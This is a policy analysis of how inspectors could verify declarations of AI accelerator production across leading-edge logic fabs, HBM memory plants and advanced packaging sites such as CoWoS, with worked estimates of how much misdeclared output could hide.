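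A production declaration could work similarly. The fab would give each lot a provisional category based on its mask set, and the packaging plant would confirm or correct it. The lot number would have to stay with the dies after the plant cut up the wafer.

### What a 1% misdeclaration could hide

Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs produced about 640,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre family in the fourth quarter of 2025. It divided TSMC's revenue from the process by an assumed price of $17,500 per wafer, then scaled up for other manufacturers. For the calculation below, suppose that operators had declared 1% of those wafers as phone chips when the wafers actually carried accelerator dies. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

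The standard formula for dies per wafer is N = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 800-square-millimetre die, this gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misdeclared wafers | 1% of 640,000 | 6,400 |
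| Dies before yield losses | 6,400 × 65 | 416,000 |
| Working dies | 50 to 85% of 416,000 | 208,000 to 354,000 |
| Packages started | Two dies each | 104,000 to 177,000 |
| Finished accelerators | 95% survive packaging | 99,000 to 168,000 |

The 50 to 85% yield range is Epoch's figure for advanced processes. Yields fall as dies get larger, so the lower half of the resulting range is more likely. Epoch puts packaging yields at 95 to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the version used in the B200, so 95% is slightly high. Epoch also excludes a 3-millimetre edge of the wafer, which would reduce the result by about 5%.

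Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the cost of the logic in each B200 at about $900. As a rough check, a $17,500 wafer would then supply the logic for about 19 packages, and 6,400 wafers would supply enough for about 124,000, before packaging losses.

Chiam and colleagues estimate far fewer accelerators per wafer for newer products. They calculate that 25% of the N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, could instead yield about 0.7 million Nvidia Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. At those rates, 6,400 wafers would yield about 41,000 Rubins or 88,000 TPUs. Rubin uses a newer process, and the estimate may also include wafers for the processors and switches that go with each accelerator.

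Even 40,000 chips is 2,500 times the 16 that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, and that limit is counted in H100s, an older and slower Nvidia chip. Yet 6,400 wafers make only 256 full lots, fewer than three a day across all the world's fabs of this class. Ordinary scrap can amount to a similar number of wafers, so inspectors who compared only quarterly totals could easily miss the 6,400. They would need to reconcile individual lots.

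Chiplets could raise the number, because smaller dies waste less of the wafer's edge and a smaller share of them fail. If an operator used the same 6,400 wafers for 100-square-millimetre chiplets, with 640 to a wafer, an 85% yield and sixteen in each package, it could start about 218,000 packages. A real design would lose some of this gain to the circuits that connect the chiplets.

All these figures assume that memory and packaging were available. Epoch estimates that each B200 uses about $2,900 of HBM, so the 104,000 to 177,000 packages in the example would need $300 million to $510 million of HBM, or 3 to 5% of what was sold that quarter. Epoch also estimates that the four big US designers took 97% of the supply, which left about $340 million for everybody else. A diversion barely visible among the logic wafers would therefore have needed most of the remaining HBM, and possibly more than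 all of it. Epoch warns that its HBM estimate for that quarter depends heavily on assumptions about stock. An operator could also store the dies until memory became easier to get, so inspectors should compare dies and memory over several quarters.

The example is still about the right size for 2026. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, and N5 made up 28% of its wafer revenue. If about 85% of total revenue came from wafers and prices had not changed, TSMC alone shipped about 635,000 N5-family wafers, compared with Epoch's estimate of 576,000 in late 2025. For N3, TrendForce reported a capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, so 1% of a quarter's capacity is about 5,000 wafers.

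### When AI takes most of a fab

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Both figures include accelerators and the processors and networking chips that surround them. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) overstates the accelerators' share by attributing the whole 86% to them. A declaration limited to accelerators would cover a smaller share of N3 output in both years.

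The figures are also not directly comparable with Epoch's estimate of about a tenth for 2025, which covers only four companies' accelerators across the 3- to 5-nanometre processes. The difference comes partly from definitions and partly from the main accelerator families all moving to N3 in 2026.

The SemiAnalysis estimates date from March 2026, and the 2027 figure is a forecast from the firm's model. Later data are consistent with them but do not give the AI share of N3. In May, TrendForce relayed a report that demand still exceeded supply despite the added N3 capacity. In the third quarter, high-performance computing accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue, up from 66% in the second, and phones accounted for 21%. High-performance computing is a broader category than AI, as Market Business News notes, and the percentages cover all of TSMC's processes.

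The main objection to declaring whole fabs is that it exposes unrelated production, and this objection weakens as the AI share rises. If AI takes a tenth of the wafers, full reporting exposes nine unrelated wafers for each AI wafer. At 60% it exposes two for every three AI wafers, and at 86% about one for every six. Nearly all N3 wafers come from Fab 18 in Tainan, so AI's share of all N3 wafers is roughly its share there. If the 2027 forecast is roughly right, the parties could treat every N3 wafer at that site as an AI wafer unless the operator used the mask register to show otherwise. TSMC might then find it worthwhile to put the remaining phone chips in one phase and ask for lighter reporting there. Inspectors should sample that phase more often than the others, because a mislabelled accelerator lot would attract the least attention there.

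The same rule would be premature for N2. Phone makers are moving to it, partly because N3 is so hard to get. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share of the leading edge will fall from nearly 100% at N3 to less than half at N2, as AI chips take up more of the capacity. The N2 fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung are therefore likely to make large numbers of both AI chips and other chips, and telling them apart would depend mostly on the mask register.

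The parties could make this a general rule by requiring whole-fab reporting for any phase where AI products made up more than half of wafer starts over the past year. But that share would depend on the operator's own labels, and an operator just above the limit would gain by labelling some accelerator wafers as something else. Once a phase exceeds the limit, it should therefore stay under whole-fab reporting for at least two years, and an inspector should check the labels before that reporting ends.

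## High-bandwidth memory: declaring the DRAM fab, the stacking line or both

Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the HBM produced outside China. SK hynix, the largest, had 56.4% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to market research cited in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a filing for its US share listing. All three make the memory dies in one building and stack them in another, which may be on a different campus or in a different country. A declaration could cover either stage or both.

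### From DRAM wafer to tested stack

HBM begins in an ordinary DRAM fab, on the same processes and mostly the same machines as memory for PCs and phones, but its dies have a different design. Each die needs room for thousands of through-silicon vias (TSVs) and relies on the base die at the bottom of the stack to communicate with the processor, so it can't be sold as PC memory. A wafer can therefore no longer become ordinary memory once the fab prints the first layers of an HBM design, weeks before it has any TSVs. A wafer printed with an ordinary DRAM design can't become HBM either, because its dies have no room for TSVs.

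The fab usually makes the through-silicon vias (TSVs) after forming the transistors and capacitors but before completing the upper wiring. It etches deep, narrow holes and fills them with copper. At this point the vias end inside the wafer, which is still about 775 micrometres thick. Some high-capacity server memory also uses TSVs to stack DRAM dies, so they are a good sign of HBM but not proof, and the mask set is better evidence.

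Next, a wafer test identifies the working dies. The stacking plant glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds the back down to a few tens of micrometres to expose the ends of the vias, adds solder bumps and cuts out the dies. It then stacks the working dies, usually 8 or 12 high, on a wafer of uncut base dies. SK hynix melts the bumps and fills the gaps between layers with a moulding compound, while Samsung and Micron press the layers together with heat and a thin film. Finally, the plant cuts the base wafer into stacks and tests each one. The Korea Times (2026) calls packaging done before the wafer is cut "wafer-level packaging", and SK hynix uses this term for its new HBM lines.

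An inspector can count wafers at the fab, working dies after the wafer test and stacks after the final test. The wafer test matters most for a declaration because it is the first step that shows how many dies are usable. The company may run this test at the fab or at the stacking site.

### The suppliers' sites

SK hynix names its fabs in its filing. For Samsung and Micron, the most recent overview is a newspaper article, *The HBM production map, long centered on Korea, is shifting* (Lee, 2026). It cites industry sources who estimate that Korean plants make about 80% of the world's HBM. Older company statements fill some of the gaps. This table covers the fabs that process DRAM wafers for HBM or could do so.

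| Wafer fab | Status | Part in HBM | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix Icheon (M10, M14, M16) | Producing DRAM, March 2026 | At least one of the three feeds HBM | SK hynix; Lee |
| SK hynix Cheongju M15X | First wafers in early 2026 | Mainly HBM and high-performance DRAM | SK hynix |
| SK hynix Cheongju M15 | Producing NAND flash, March 2026 | TSV work on HBM wafers | Company, 2024 |
| SK hynix Yongin | First cleanroom due in early 2027 | Planned | SK hynix; Lee |
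| SK hynix Wuxi (C2, C2F) | Producing DRAM, March 2026 | None confirmed | SK hynix |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek | Producing, August 2026 | Expanding HBM capacity | Lee |
| Samsung Hwaseong | Producing DRAM, on older statements | None confirmed | Company |
| Micron Taichung | Producing, August 2026 | Feeds HBM | Lee for Taiwan; company for the city |
| Micron Taoyuan | Producing DRAM, on older statements | None confirmed | Company |
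| Micron Hiroshima | Producing, August 2026 | Probably feeds HBM | Lee for Japan; company for the city |
| Micron Boise, Idaho | Under construction; first wafers due in mid-2027 | Possible | Company, 2025 |
| Micron Clay, New York | First fab due in the third quarter of 2030 | Possible | Congressional Research Service |

The second table lists the sites that stack and test HBM.

| Stacking site | Status | Basis |
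|---|---|---|
| SK hynix Icheon | Producing, March 2026 | SK hynix |
| SK hynix Cheongju, existing lines | Producing, March 2026 | SK hynix |
| SK hynix Cheongju P&T7 | Under construction; wafer test due October 2027, packaging February 2028 | SK hynix |
| SK hynix West Lafayette, Indiana | Under construction; first cleanroom due in the second half of 2028 | SK hynix |
| Samsung Cheonan | Producing and expanding, August 2026 | Lee |
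| Samsung Onyang | Investing in HBM, August 2026 | Lee |
| Micron Taichung | Producing, on older statements | Company, 2023 |
| Micron Singapore | Start planned for 2026; expanding in August | Company, 2025; Lee |

SK hynix also packages chips in Chongqing and uses a plant in Wuxi run by a joint venture in which it holds 45%. Neither plant is confirmed to be involved in HBM production, but both belong on a list of places to check.

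A list based on company documents could easily be wrong, as the filing shows. Its table of fabs on 31 March 2026 omits M15X, although SK hynix reports elsewhere in the filing that wafers entered the fab that quarter. The table also lists M15 only as a fab for NAND, or storage memory, but SK hynix said in April 2024 that it was expanding TSV capacity there for HBM. A party that declared only its "DRAM fabs" could in good faith leave out a building that every stack might depend on. The declaration should therefore cover each step of HBM production, wherever it takes place.

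Purdue University's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion advanced packaging production facility* (2026) describes a groundbreaking in Indiana on 27 August, but a photograph taken the day before shows the cleanroom already taking shape. SK hynix expects the plant to start operating in the second half of 2028. Its table of projects has the cleanroom opening in the same period, before the company installs equipment, so production could easily slip into 2029.

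### Three ways to draw the list

A declaration covering only stacking would currently list about six campuses: Icheon, Cheongju, Cheonan, Onyang, Taichung and Singapore, if that site has started on schedule. Inspectors there would see little unrelated production.

The main weakness of declaring only the stacking line is that a party could stockpile wafers. It could build up a stock at an undeclared DRAM fab and stack the dies later at an unlisted site, including one owned by an OSAT or a Chinese memory company. HBM wafers keep for years if stored properly. On the assumptions used in the balance below, a single carrier of 25 wafers holds enough good dies for nearly 800 finished stacks, or almost 100 Nvidia B300 accelerators.

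Companies can also set up stacking lines in buildings with no history of chipmaking. In November 2024, Samsung agreed to install HBM packaging lines at Cheonan in a building leased from Samsung Display, which makes screens. A list of known semiconductor sites would not have included the building until Samsung announced the plan.

Declaring only DRAM fabs would reveal new capacity much earlier. M15X took its first wafers in early 2026, about two years before the packaging lines at P&T7 are due. But inspectors would mostly see ordinary memory. SK hynix cites estimates by the research firm Gartner that HBM brought in $33 billion of the $143 billion spent on DRAM in 2025, at more than five times the price per gigabyte of other DRAM. By those estimates, HBM made up at most about 6% of the gigabytes sold.

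HBM's share of wafers was higher because it needs more silicon per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to spend $13 billion on the world's largest HBM memory* describes HBM dies as three to four times larger than ordinary DDR5 dies. That ratio makes more sense as wafer area per gigabyte, which Micron has put at about three to one. With a ratio of three or four, HBM took roughly 15 to 20% of DRAM wafers in 2025. If every DRAM fab reported all its wafers, they would therefore expose at least four ordinary wafers for each HBM wafer, only a little better than at the logic fabs.

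This information is also commercially sensitive because the three companies could use each other's wafer starts to coordinate supply. Together they hold more than 90% of the DRAM market, and in June 2026 buyers of conventional DRAM sued in a US court, alleging antitrust violations. The reports should go only to the inspectors, who should publish no figures by company.

Declaring both stages would add a limited number of sites because Icheon, Cheongju and Taichung both make DRAM and stack it. Pyeongtaek and Hiroshima would bring the list from six campuses to eight. A capability rule would also add Hwaseong, Wuxi and Taoyuan, which make DRAM but have no confirmed part in HBM, for a total of eleven. Declaring both stages would let inspectors compare the wafers leaving the fabs with the stacks leaving the stacking lines.

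Declaring both is the best of the three choices, but the two stages need different levels of reporting. The strict capability rule suggested earlier for HBM suits the stacking lines. The lighter rule for logic fabs works better for DRAM fabs, with detailed reports only for wafers printed with an HBM mask set. SK hynix runs its fabs at full capacity around the clock, so any undeclared HBM wafers would displace ordinary ones. Inspectors could look for the resulting shortfall by comparing total wafer starts with sales of ordinary memory.

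### Matching wafers with stacks

Suppose a fab starts 30,000 HBM wafers in a month and sends all the good dies to one stacking plant, which makes 12-high stacks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that an HBM stack covers 11 by 11 millimetres. If each DRAM die has the same area, 121 square millimetres, the dies-per-wafer formula used earlier gives about 524 dies per wafer. The memory companies don't publish their yields, so the percentages below are illustrative.

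| Entry | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | | 30,000 |
| Wafers finished | 2% scrapped | 29,400 |
| Dies on finished wafers | 29,400 × 524 | 15,405,600 |
| Dies that pass the wafer test | 80% | 12,324,480 |
| Recorded losses in thinning and cutting | 3% of good dies | 369,734 |
| Good dies added to stock | Counted by inspectors | 450,000 |
| Dies that should be in stacks | Good dies less losses and stock | 11,504,746 |
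| Stacks assembled | Reported by the plant | 957,000 |
| Dies in those stacks | 957,000 × 12 | 11,484,000 |
| Stacks shipped | 90% pass the final test | 861,300 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | 11,504,746 − 11,484,000 | **20,746 dies** |

The remainder, about 0.17% of the good dies, would make roughly 1,700 stacks, of which about 1,550 would pass the final test. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight 36-gigabyte stacks, so the missing dies could supply about 190 accelerators.

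Some of this gap could have innocent causes. Operators break dies without recording it, the fab and the stacking plant may close their books on different days, and a repaired die can move from the failed count to the good count. Timing errors should cancel out over several months, whereas theft or diversion would leave dies missing month after month, so inspectors should check the running total as well as each month's figure.

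A reasonable starting rule would be to investigate any monthly remainder above 0.1% of good dies, here about 12,300 dies, and to accept no more than 12,300 unexplained dies over a whole year, enough for about 115 accelerators. The month in the example would fail this test. No published data show how accurate the companies' die counts are, so the parties would need a trial period before fixing the 0.1% figure.

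Inspectors could not set the limit on unexplained memory at zero. An H100 has five active stacks of eight DRAM dies each. The 16 unmonitored H100s that the draft treaty allows therefore contain 640 dies, or 0.005% of the good dies in the example. If inspectors applied a 0.1% tolerance to the entire 2025 HBM market, worth about $35 billion, the unexplained memory could supply roughly 8,000 B300s. This assumes that HBM costs $15 a gigabyte, based on the B200, which has 192 gigabytes costing $2,900.

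The balance depends on access to test records. If inspectors knew only that wafer yield was between 75 and 85% and that 85 to 95% of stacks passed the final test, their estimate of finished stacks would range from 818,000 to 1,037,000, even without handling losses or changes in stock. The difference would supply 27,000 B300s. Yields are among a memory company's most closely guarded figures, but without them inspectors would miss any plausible diversion.

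An operator could also understate the yield. Reporting 79% instead of 80% would hide about 154,000 good dies, enough for roughly 1,400 accelerators after stacking losses. Inspectors should therefore retest a random sample of rejected dies as well as watching their destruction. They should also follow lots from start to finish, since dies stacked in October may come from wafers that the fab started in June. Lee reports that SK hynix will ship finished wafers from Korea to Indiana for packaging and testing, so the records will also have to include wafers in transit.

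Existing stocks are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls cut off the trade. That would be enough for 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The stacks sold for about $200 each, which suggests they were an older generation of HBM.

Chip designers also hold stocks of HBM. Nvidia reported $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and assumes that HBM makes up 30 to 70% of the raw materials for those GPUs. These figures imply that Nvidia held $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of HBM, and the midpoint would be enough for roughly 300,000 B300s. Every party would need to declare its stocks of HBM wafers, dies and stacks on the day the agreement began. Packaging plants would also have to account for every stack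 they received, including those in failed packages.

### Base dies and the fabs that make them

Each stack has one base die, however many layers of memory sit on top, so inspectors can use the supply of base dies as a second count of stacks. If the base die also measures 121 square millimetres and 90% of them work, the 957,000 stacks in the example need about 2,000 wafers of base dies, compared with 30,000 wafers of DRAM.

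Memory companies made their own base dies for HBM3E and earlier generations. With HBM4, some of this work is moving to logic foundries. SK hynix is working with TSMC on HBM4, a partnership TrendForce describes as a step towards a "memory foundry–like" business. Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process for the HBM4 base die. Micron makes its own HBM4 base dies but has said it will use TSMC for the next version, HBM4E.

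When TSMC supplies the base dies for SK hynix's stacks, TSMC has its own record of how many stacks SK hynix could have made. SK hynix would need TSMC's help to hide a large number of stacks, unless it had another source of base dies. Samsung keeps both the base-die and stack records itself, so inspectors would learn less from comparing them.

TSMC said in 2024 that it would offer HBM4 base dies on 12-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes. A fab that makes the 12-nanometre version would fall outside the threshold for leading-edge logic. The declaration should list it for as long as it makes HBM base dies, as it would an older fab that makes interposers. Many older fabs could make simple base dies, so a party determined to cheat could order them elsewhere. The base-die count is therefore only a check on declared supply.

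The distinction between memory and logic may also become less clear. For HBM4E and later products, SK hynix is developing custom base dies, each designed for a particular customer's accelerator. A designer could move some of the accelerator's circuits into the base die, and the definition of an accelerator die would then need to include that base die. Custom base dies would make diversion harder, because a stack built for one accelerator might not work with another, but anyone who knew how many were made for each customer could tell how many accelerators that customer planned to make.

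### How quickly a DRAM line can switch

A DRAM fab that already runs the right process can start HBM wafers as soon as it has the masks. The first finished wafers would follow a few months later if the fab or a nearby building had TSV equipment. New cleanrooms can also start quickly. SK hynix, for example, opened its M15X cleanroom in October 2025 and began processing wafers there within six months.

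Stacking capacity takes longer to expand. SK hynix reports that key chipmaking equipment can take more than a year to arrive when demand is high. According to TrendForce, SK hynix planned to begin building its P&T7 plant in April 2026, so the packaging lines will take about 22 months if they are ready in February 2028. SK hynix says wafer testing will occupy 90,000 of the plant's 150,000 square metres of cleanroom. A rival would need similar testing capacity to sell HBM in large volumes.

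Commercial suppliers must also pass their customers' tests. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that Nvidia's approval, more than manufacturing capacity, determines how much HBM4 each company can sell. Nvidia approved three suppliers in June 2026, but early estimates still put SK hynix's share of the memory for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators at 60 to 70%. A government making accelerators for itself could accept slower or less reliable stacks and skip customer approval, so inspectors should not count on that step for extra warning time.

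Lines can also switch back from HBM to ordinary DRAM. SK hynix's filing includes a Gartner forecast that ordinary DRAM would cost almost three times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, which makes HBM relatively less attractive to produce. A fab might therefore change its mix several times between annual declarations. Operators should report a new HBM mask set before its first use, and TSV or die-stacking equipment within days of its arrival. The mask report would give inspectors a few months to prepare before the first dies reached a stacking line, and the equipment report would reveal stacking capacity that no memory company had yet announced.

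## Advanced packaging plants of TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung

An accelerator cannot use an HBM stack until a packaging plant joins the stack to a logic die. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan with its CoWoS process. Two outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, do part of it under contract. Intel and Samsung have their own processes.

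### How CoWoS works

CoWoS has two stages, chip-on-wafer and on-substrate. It starts with a wafer of interposers. In the standard version, CoWoS-S, each interposer is a piece of silicon with wiring and through-silicon vias (TSVs) but usually no transistors.

In the chip-on-wafer stage, the plant places tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the uncut interposer wafer and solders them to it through thousands of tiny bumps. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer to expose the vias, adds larger bumps and cuts the wafer into modules. Each module holds the logic and memory of one accelerator.

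In the on-substrate stage, the plant mounts the module on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that spreads the module's dense connections to match the wider spacing on a server board. It then adds a lid and tests the package. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia die spends one to four weeks in wafer testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing.

Nvidia's Blackwell uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, which replaces the large silicon interposer with a layer of organic wiring that contains small silicon bridges. A third version, CoWoS-R, uses organic wiring without the bridges. All three versions are made in the same two stages.

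TSMC keeps most of the chip-on-wafer work and passes much of the on-substrate work to outside assembly and test companies, mainly Amkor and ASE's subsidiary SPIL. In 2024 the trade press reported that TSMC had also begun giving SPIL some chip-on-wafer work. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, attributes ASE's growth mainly to TSMC's shortage of CoWoS capacity and to gradual outsourcing.

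A declaration should include a main entry with full reporting for any plant that does chip-on-wafer work, because such a plant can turn loose dies and HBM stacks into accelerators. A plant that only mounts modules can't do this, so a minor entry that records modules received and packages shipped would be enough. That entry is still needed because many finished accelerators ship from the contractor's plant rather than TSMC's.

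### Why packaging belongs at the core of the list

Each HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, and HBM4 has twice as many. An ordinary substrate can't carry wiring that dense, so practically every chip with HBM needs an interposer or a bridge, as The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* notes. TechSoda reports that nearly every high-end accelerator passes through CoWoS. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that all AI customers work with TSMC, according to NOWnews's *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026).

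The four big designers accounted for about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, which shows that packaging plants do little work unrelated to AI. That share doesn't measure how many accelerators are made without CoWoS.

Inspectors can also identify AI accelerators more easily at a packaging plant than at a logic fab, because the HBM now sits next to the die. One module is normally one accelerator, so inspectors can count units instead of estimating them from wafers and yields. When it opened its packaging plant in Zhunan, TSMC (2023) said that its systems there built a complete production history for each die. An inspector could use these records to trace a finished module back to a logic wafer and to particular HBM stacks.

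A plant could hide accelerators most easily by reporting working packages as failed. In August 2026 Jun He, a TSMC vice president, said yields for very large packages were above 98%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). A plant that achieved 98% and reported 95% could divert three working accelerators out of every hundred it started. Rejected packages therefore need the same retesting and supervised destruction as rejected HBM dies.

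### The sites in October 2026

Tom's Hardware counted 11 TSMC packaging plants in Taiwan in June 2026, but Jun He said in August that the company ran 10. The two counts may define buildings differently, or differ on the new site in Chiayi, where the first lines were due to start production during 2026. The plants are on seven campuses. Using one entry per campus, with the buildings listed underneath, would work here as it does for logic fabs.

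| Site | Work | Status | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC AP1, Hsinchu | CoWoS unconfirmed | Operating, June 2026 | Check lines | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC AP2 (A–C), Tainan | CoWoS unconfirmed | Operating, June 2026 | Check lines | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC AP3, Longtan | CoWoS, on older reports | Operating, June 2026 | Main | Tom's Hardware; trade press for CoWoS |
| TSMC AP5, Taichung | CoWoS, on older reports | Operating and expanding, June 2026 | Main | Tom's Hardware; trade press for CoWoS |
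| TSMC AP6 (A–C), Zhunan | CoWoS, die stacking, phone packaging, testing | Operating and expanding, June 2026 | Main | TSMC; Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC AP7, Chiayi | Die stacking; panel packaging planned | Phase 2 due to start in 2026, phase 1 in 2027 | Main | TrendForce; Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC AP8, Tainan | CoWoS | Operating and expanding, June 2026 | Main | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC Arizona | CoWoS planned | Under construction; expected in 2029 | Main, later | The Vanguard USA |
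| ASE Kaohsiung | On-substrate; ASE's own dense packaging | Operating, on older statements | Main for lines that join logic and HBM | Company |
| SPIL, Taichung area | On-substrate; some chip-on-wafer | Operating, on older reports | Main for chip-on-wafer lines, otherwise minor | Trade press, 2024 |
| Amkor Songdo, South Korea | Interposer packaging; EMIB planned | Operating, on older statements | Main | Company; trade press for EMIB |
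| Amkor Peoria, Arizona | CoWoS-compatible packaging planned | Under construction; expected in 2028 | Main if it does both stages | Company for site; The Vanguard USA for date |
| Intel Rio Rancho, New Mexico | EMIB and die stacking | Operating, on older statements | Main | Company, 2024 |
| Intel Penang, Malaysia | Advanced packaging planned | Under construction in 2025 | Main, later | Company |
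| Samsung Cheonan | I-Cube, Samsung's interposer process; HBM stacking | Operating, on older statements for I-Cube | Main | Company |

The entries for ASE, SPIL, Amkor, Intel and Samsung are less certain than those for TSMC. Companies readily announce new buildings but seldom say which stage each line performs, so the parties would need to settle those entries through a first round of declarations and visits.

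TSMC converted AP8 from an Innolux LCD panel factory. Samsung's leased building in Cheonan also came from a display maker. Tom's Hardware expected AP8 to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, which would be nearly a third of TSMC's total on the higher estimates given below.

The list will also grow. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) puts TSMC's planned fabs and packaging plants at 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, but doesn't count the packaging plants separately. TSMC plans six to eight phases at Chiayi alone, according to Chen's *TSMC reveals dual purpose behind Chiayi AP7 plant as Yunlin expansion looms*.

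No TSMC site outside Taiwan could do this work in September 2026, so the company was flying wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* describes. In December 2025 TrendForce relayed a Liberty Times report that TSMC could no longer wait for a new packaging site outside its Phoenix campus and would reuse space it already had there. If so, the packaging lines would share a campus with Fab 21, and inspectors could follow a die from wafer to finished accelerator at one site.

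### How Intel's process differs

Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges inside the organic substrate instead of an interposer wafer. The plant places the logic dies and HBM stacks directly on top. EMIB-T, the version meant for large AI packages, also has TSVs through the bridges. Because the plant joins the parts and mounts them on the substrate in one operation, any site that runs EMIB-T with HBM needs a main entry, whether it belongs to Intel or Amkor.

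TecnoAndroid cites Taiwanese analysts who estimate that Intel's EMIB-T capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The low end of the 2027 range is about equal to TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023.

What Intel makes today is less clear. TrendForce reports Intel's claim that EMIB-T already allows packages of more than six reticles (a reticle is the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure). Wei said in October that he knew of no company besides TSMC producing packages of even five reticles, according to 张. Both statements could be true, because Intel was describing what its process can do and Wei was describing production. Under a capability rule, Intel's claim would be enough to put its plants on the list.

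Samsung's I-Cube is closer to CoWoS because it also places logic and HBM on an interposer. Rebellions uses it for its Rebel accelerator. Samsung can make the logic die, the memory and the package itself, so inspectors would have fewer outside records to compare with Samsung's own. Its packaging plants may deserve more frequent visits than their small output alone would justify.

### Fabs that make interposers

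TSMC makes many of its silicon interposers in its own older fabs, and UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, has also supplied them. On 8 October 2026 GlobalFoundries agreed to make interposers for TSMC at its fab in Malta, New York, under a five-year deal it valued at $2 billion. The Vanguard USA reports that volume production should start ramping up in the first half of 2028, and CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC* says the company expects Malta to be the first American source.

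Malta makes no 5-nanometre chips, so it would not be on the list of logic fabs. Under the output rule suggested earlier, it would join the declaration when it shipped its first interposers and would report only the lines that make them.

Each CoWoS-S module uses one interposer, so inspectors can check the number of interposers a fab ships against the number of modules a packaging plant makes. This check is weaker for CoWoS-L because, although a package may contain several bridges, they are so small that one wafer yields a great many, and a modest hidden stock could supply many accelerators. CoWoS-R has no silicon part to count. Interposer fabs should therefore have minor entries in the declaration, which should not rely on them to detect missing accelerators.

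### How much capacity there is

Epoch AI uses analysts' figures for CoWoS capacity of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, it uses a forecast of 90,000 to 110,000.

More recent reports give higher figures. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relayed an estimate that TSMC could reach 120,000 to 140,000. In October, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cited a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of more than 130,000 for 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave just over 106,000.

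The October figures may both be right. Investors quoted by TrendForce expect TSMC to package about 1.3 million units in 2026, presumably wafers, or an average of 108,000 a month. The lower figure therefore looks like the average for the year and the higher one like the year-end rate. A declaration should include both, because a plant that doubles its capacity during a year has an average well below its year-end rate.

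Forecasts in this industry go out of date quickly. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC to have capacity for 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, about a third less than the 130,000 now reported. For 2027, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a minimum of 200,000, and Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000.

OSATs add to the uncertainty. The June estimate of almost 200,000 wafers a month for the whole industry includes 50,000 to 60,000 of new capacity at TSMC's partners. If some of those partners' lines only mount modules that TSMC has already made, the total includes the same accelerators twice. Reporting module production and mounting separately would prevent this.

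Epoch AI converts wafer counts into accelerator counts by laying out each product's dies and HBM stacks, estimating the interposer's size and calculating how many interposers fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. The table below uses a simpler version, which assumes square interposers, a 3-millimetre unusable edge around the wafer and logic dies of 800 square millimetres. The first two rows add 10% to the area of the dies and stacks for the gaps between them, and the third uses the 5.5-reticle package that TSMC now produces.

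| Package | Interposer area | Packages per wafer | Accelerators a year from 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logic die, six HBM positions (H100 size) | 1,680 mm² | 29 | 331,000 |
| Two logic dies, eight HBM stacks (B200 size) | 2,820 mm² | 16 | 182,000 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,720 mm² | 9 | 103,000 |

For the B200 size, the calculation is 1,000 wafers × 12 months × 16 packages × 95% yield. Real interposers are not all square. A yield of 98% would raise each result by about 3%. The number of packages falls as their size grows, but each larger package does more computing, so a limit on accelerators would need to count computing power as well as units.

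Outside capacity estimates of 90,000 and 140,000 wafers a month differ by enough to make about 9 million B200-size accelerators a year. They are therefore no use for checking a declaration, and inspectors would have to count modules inside the plants.

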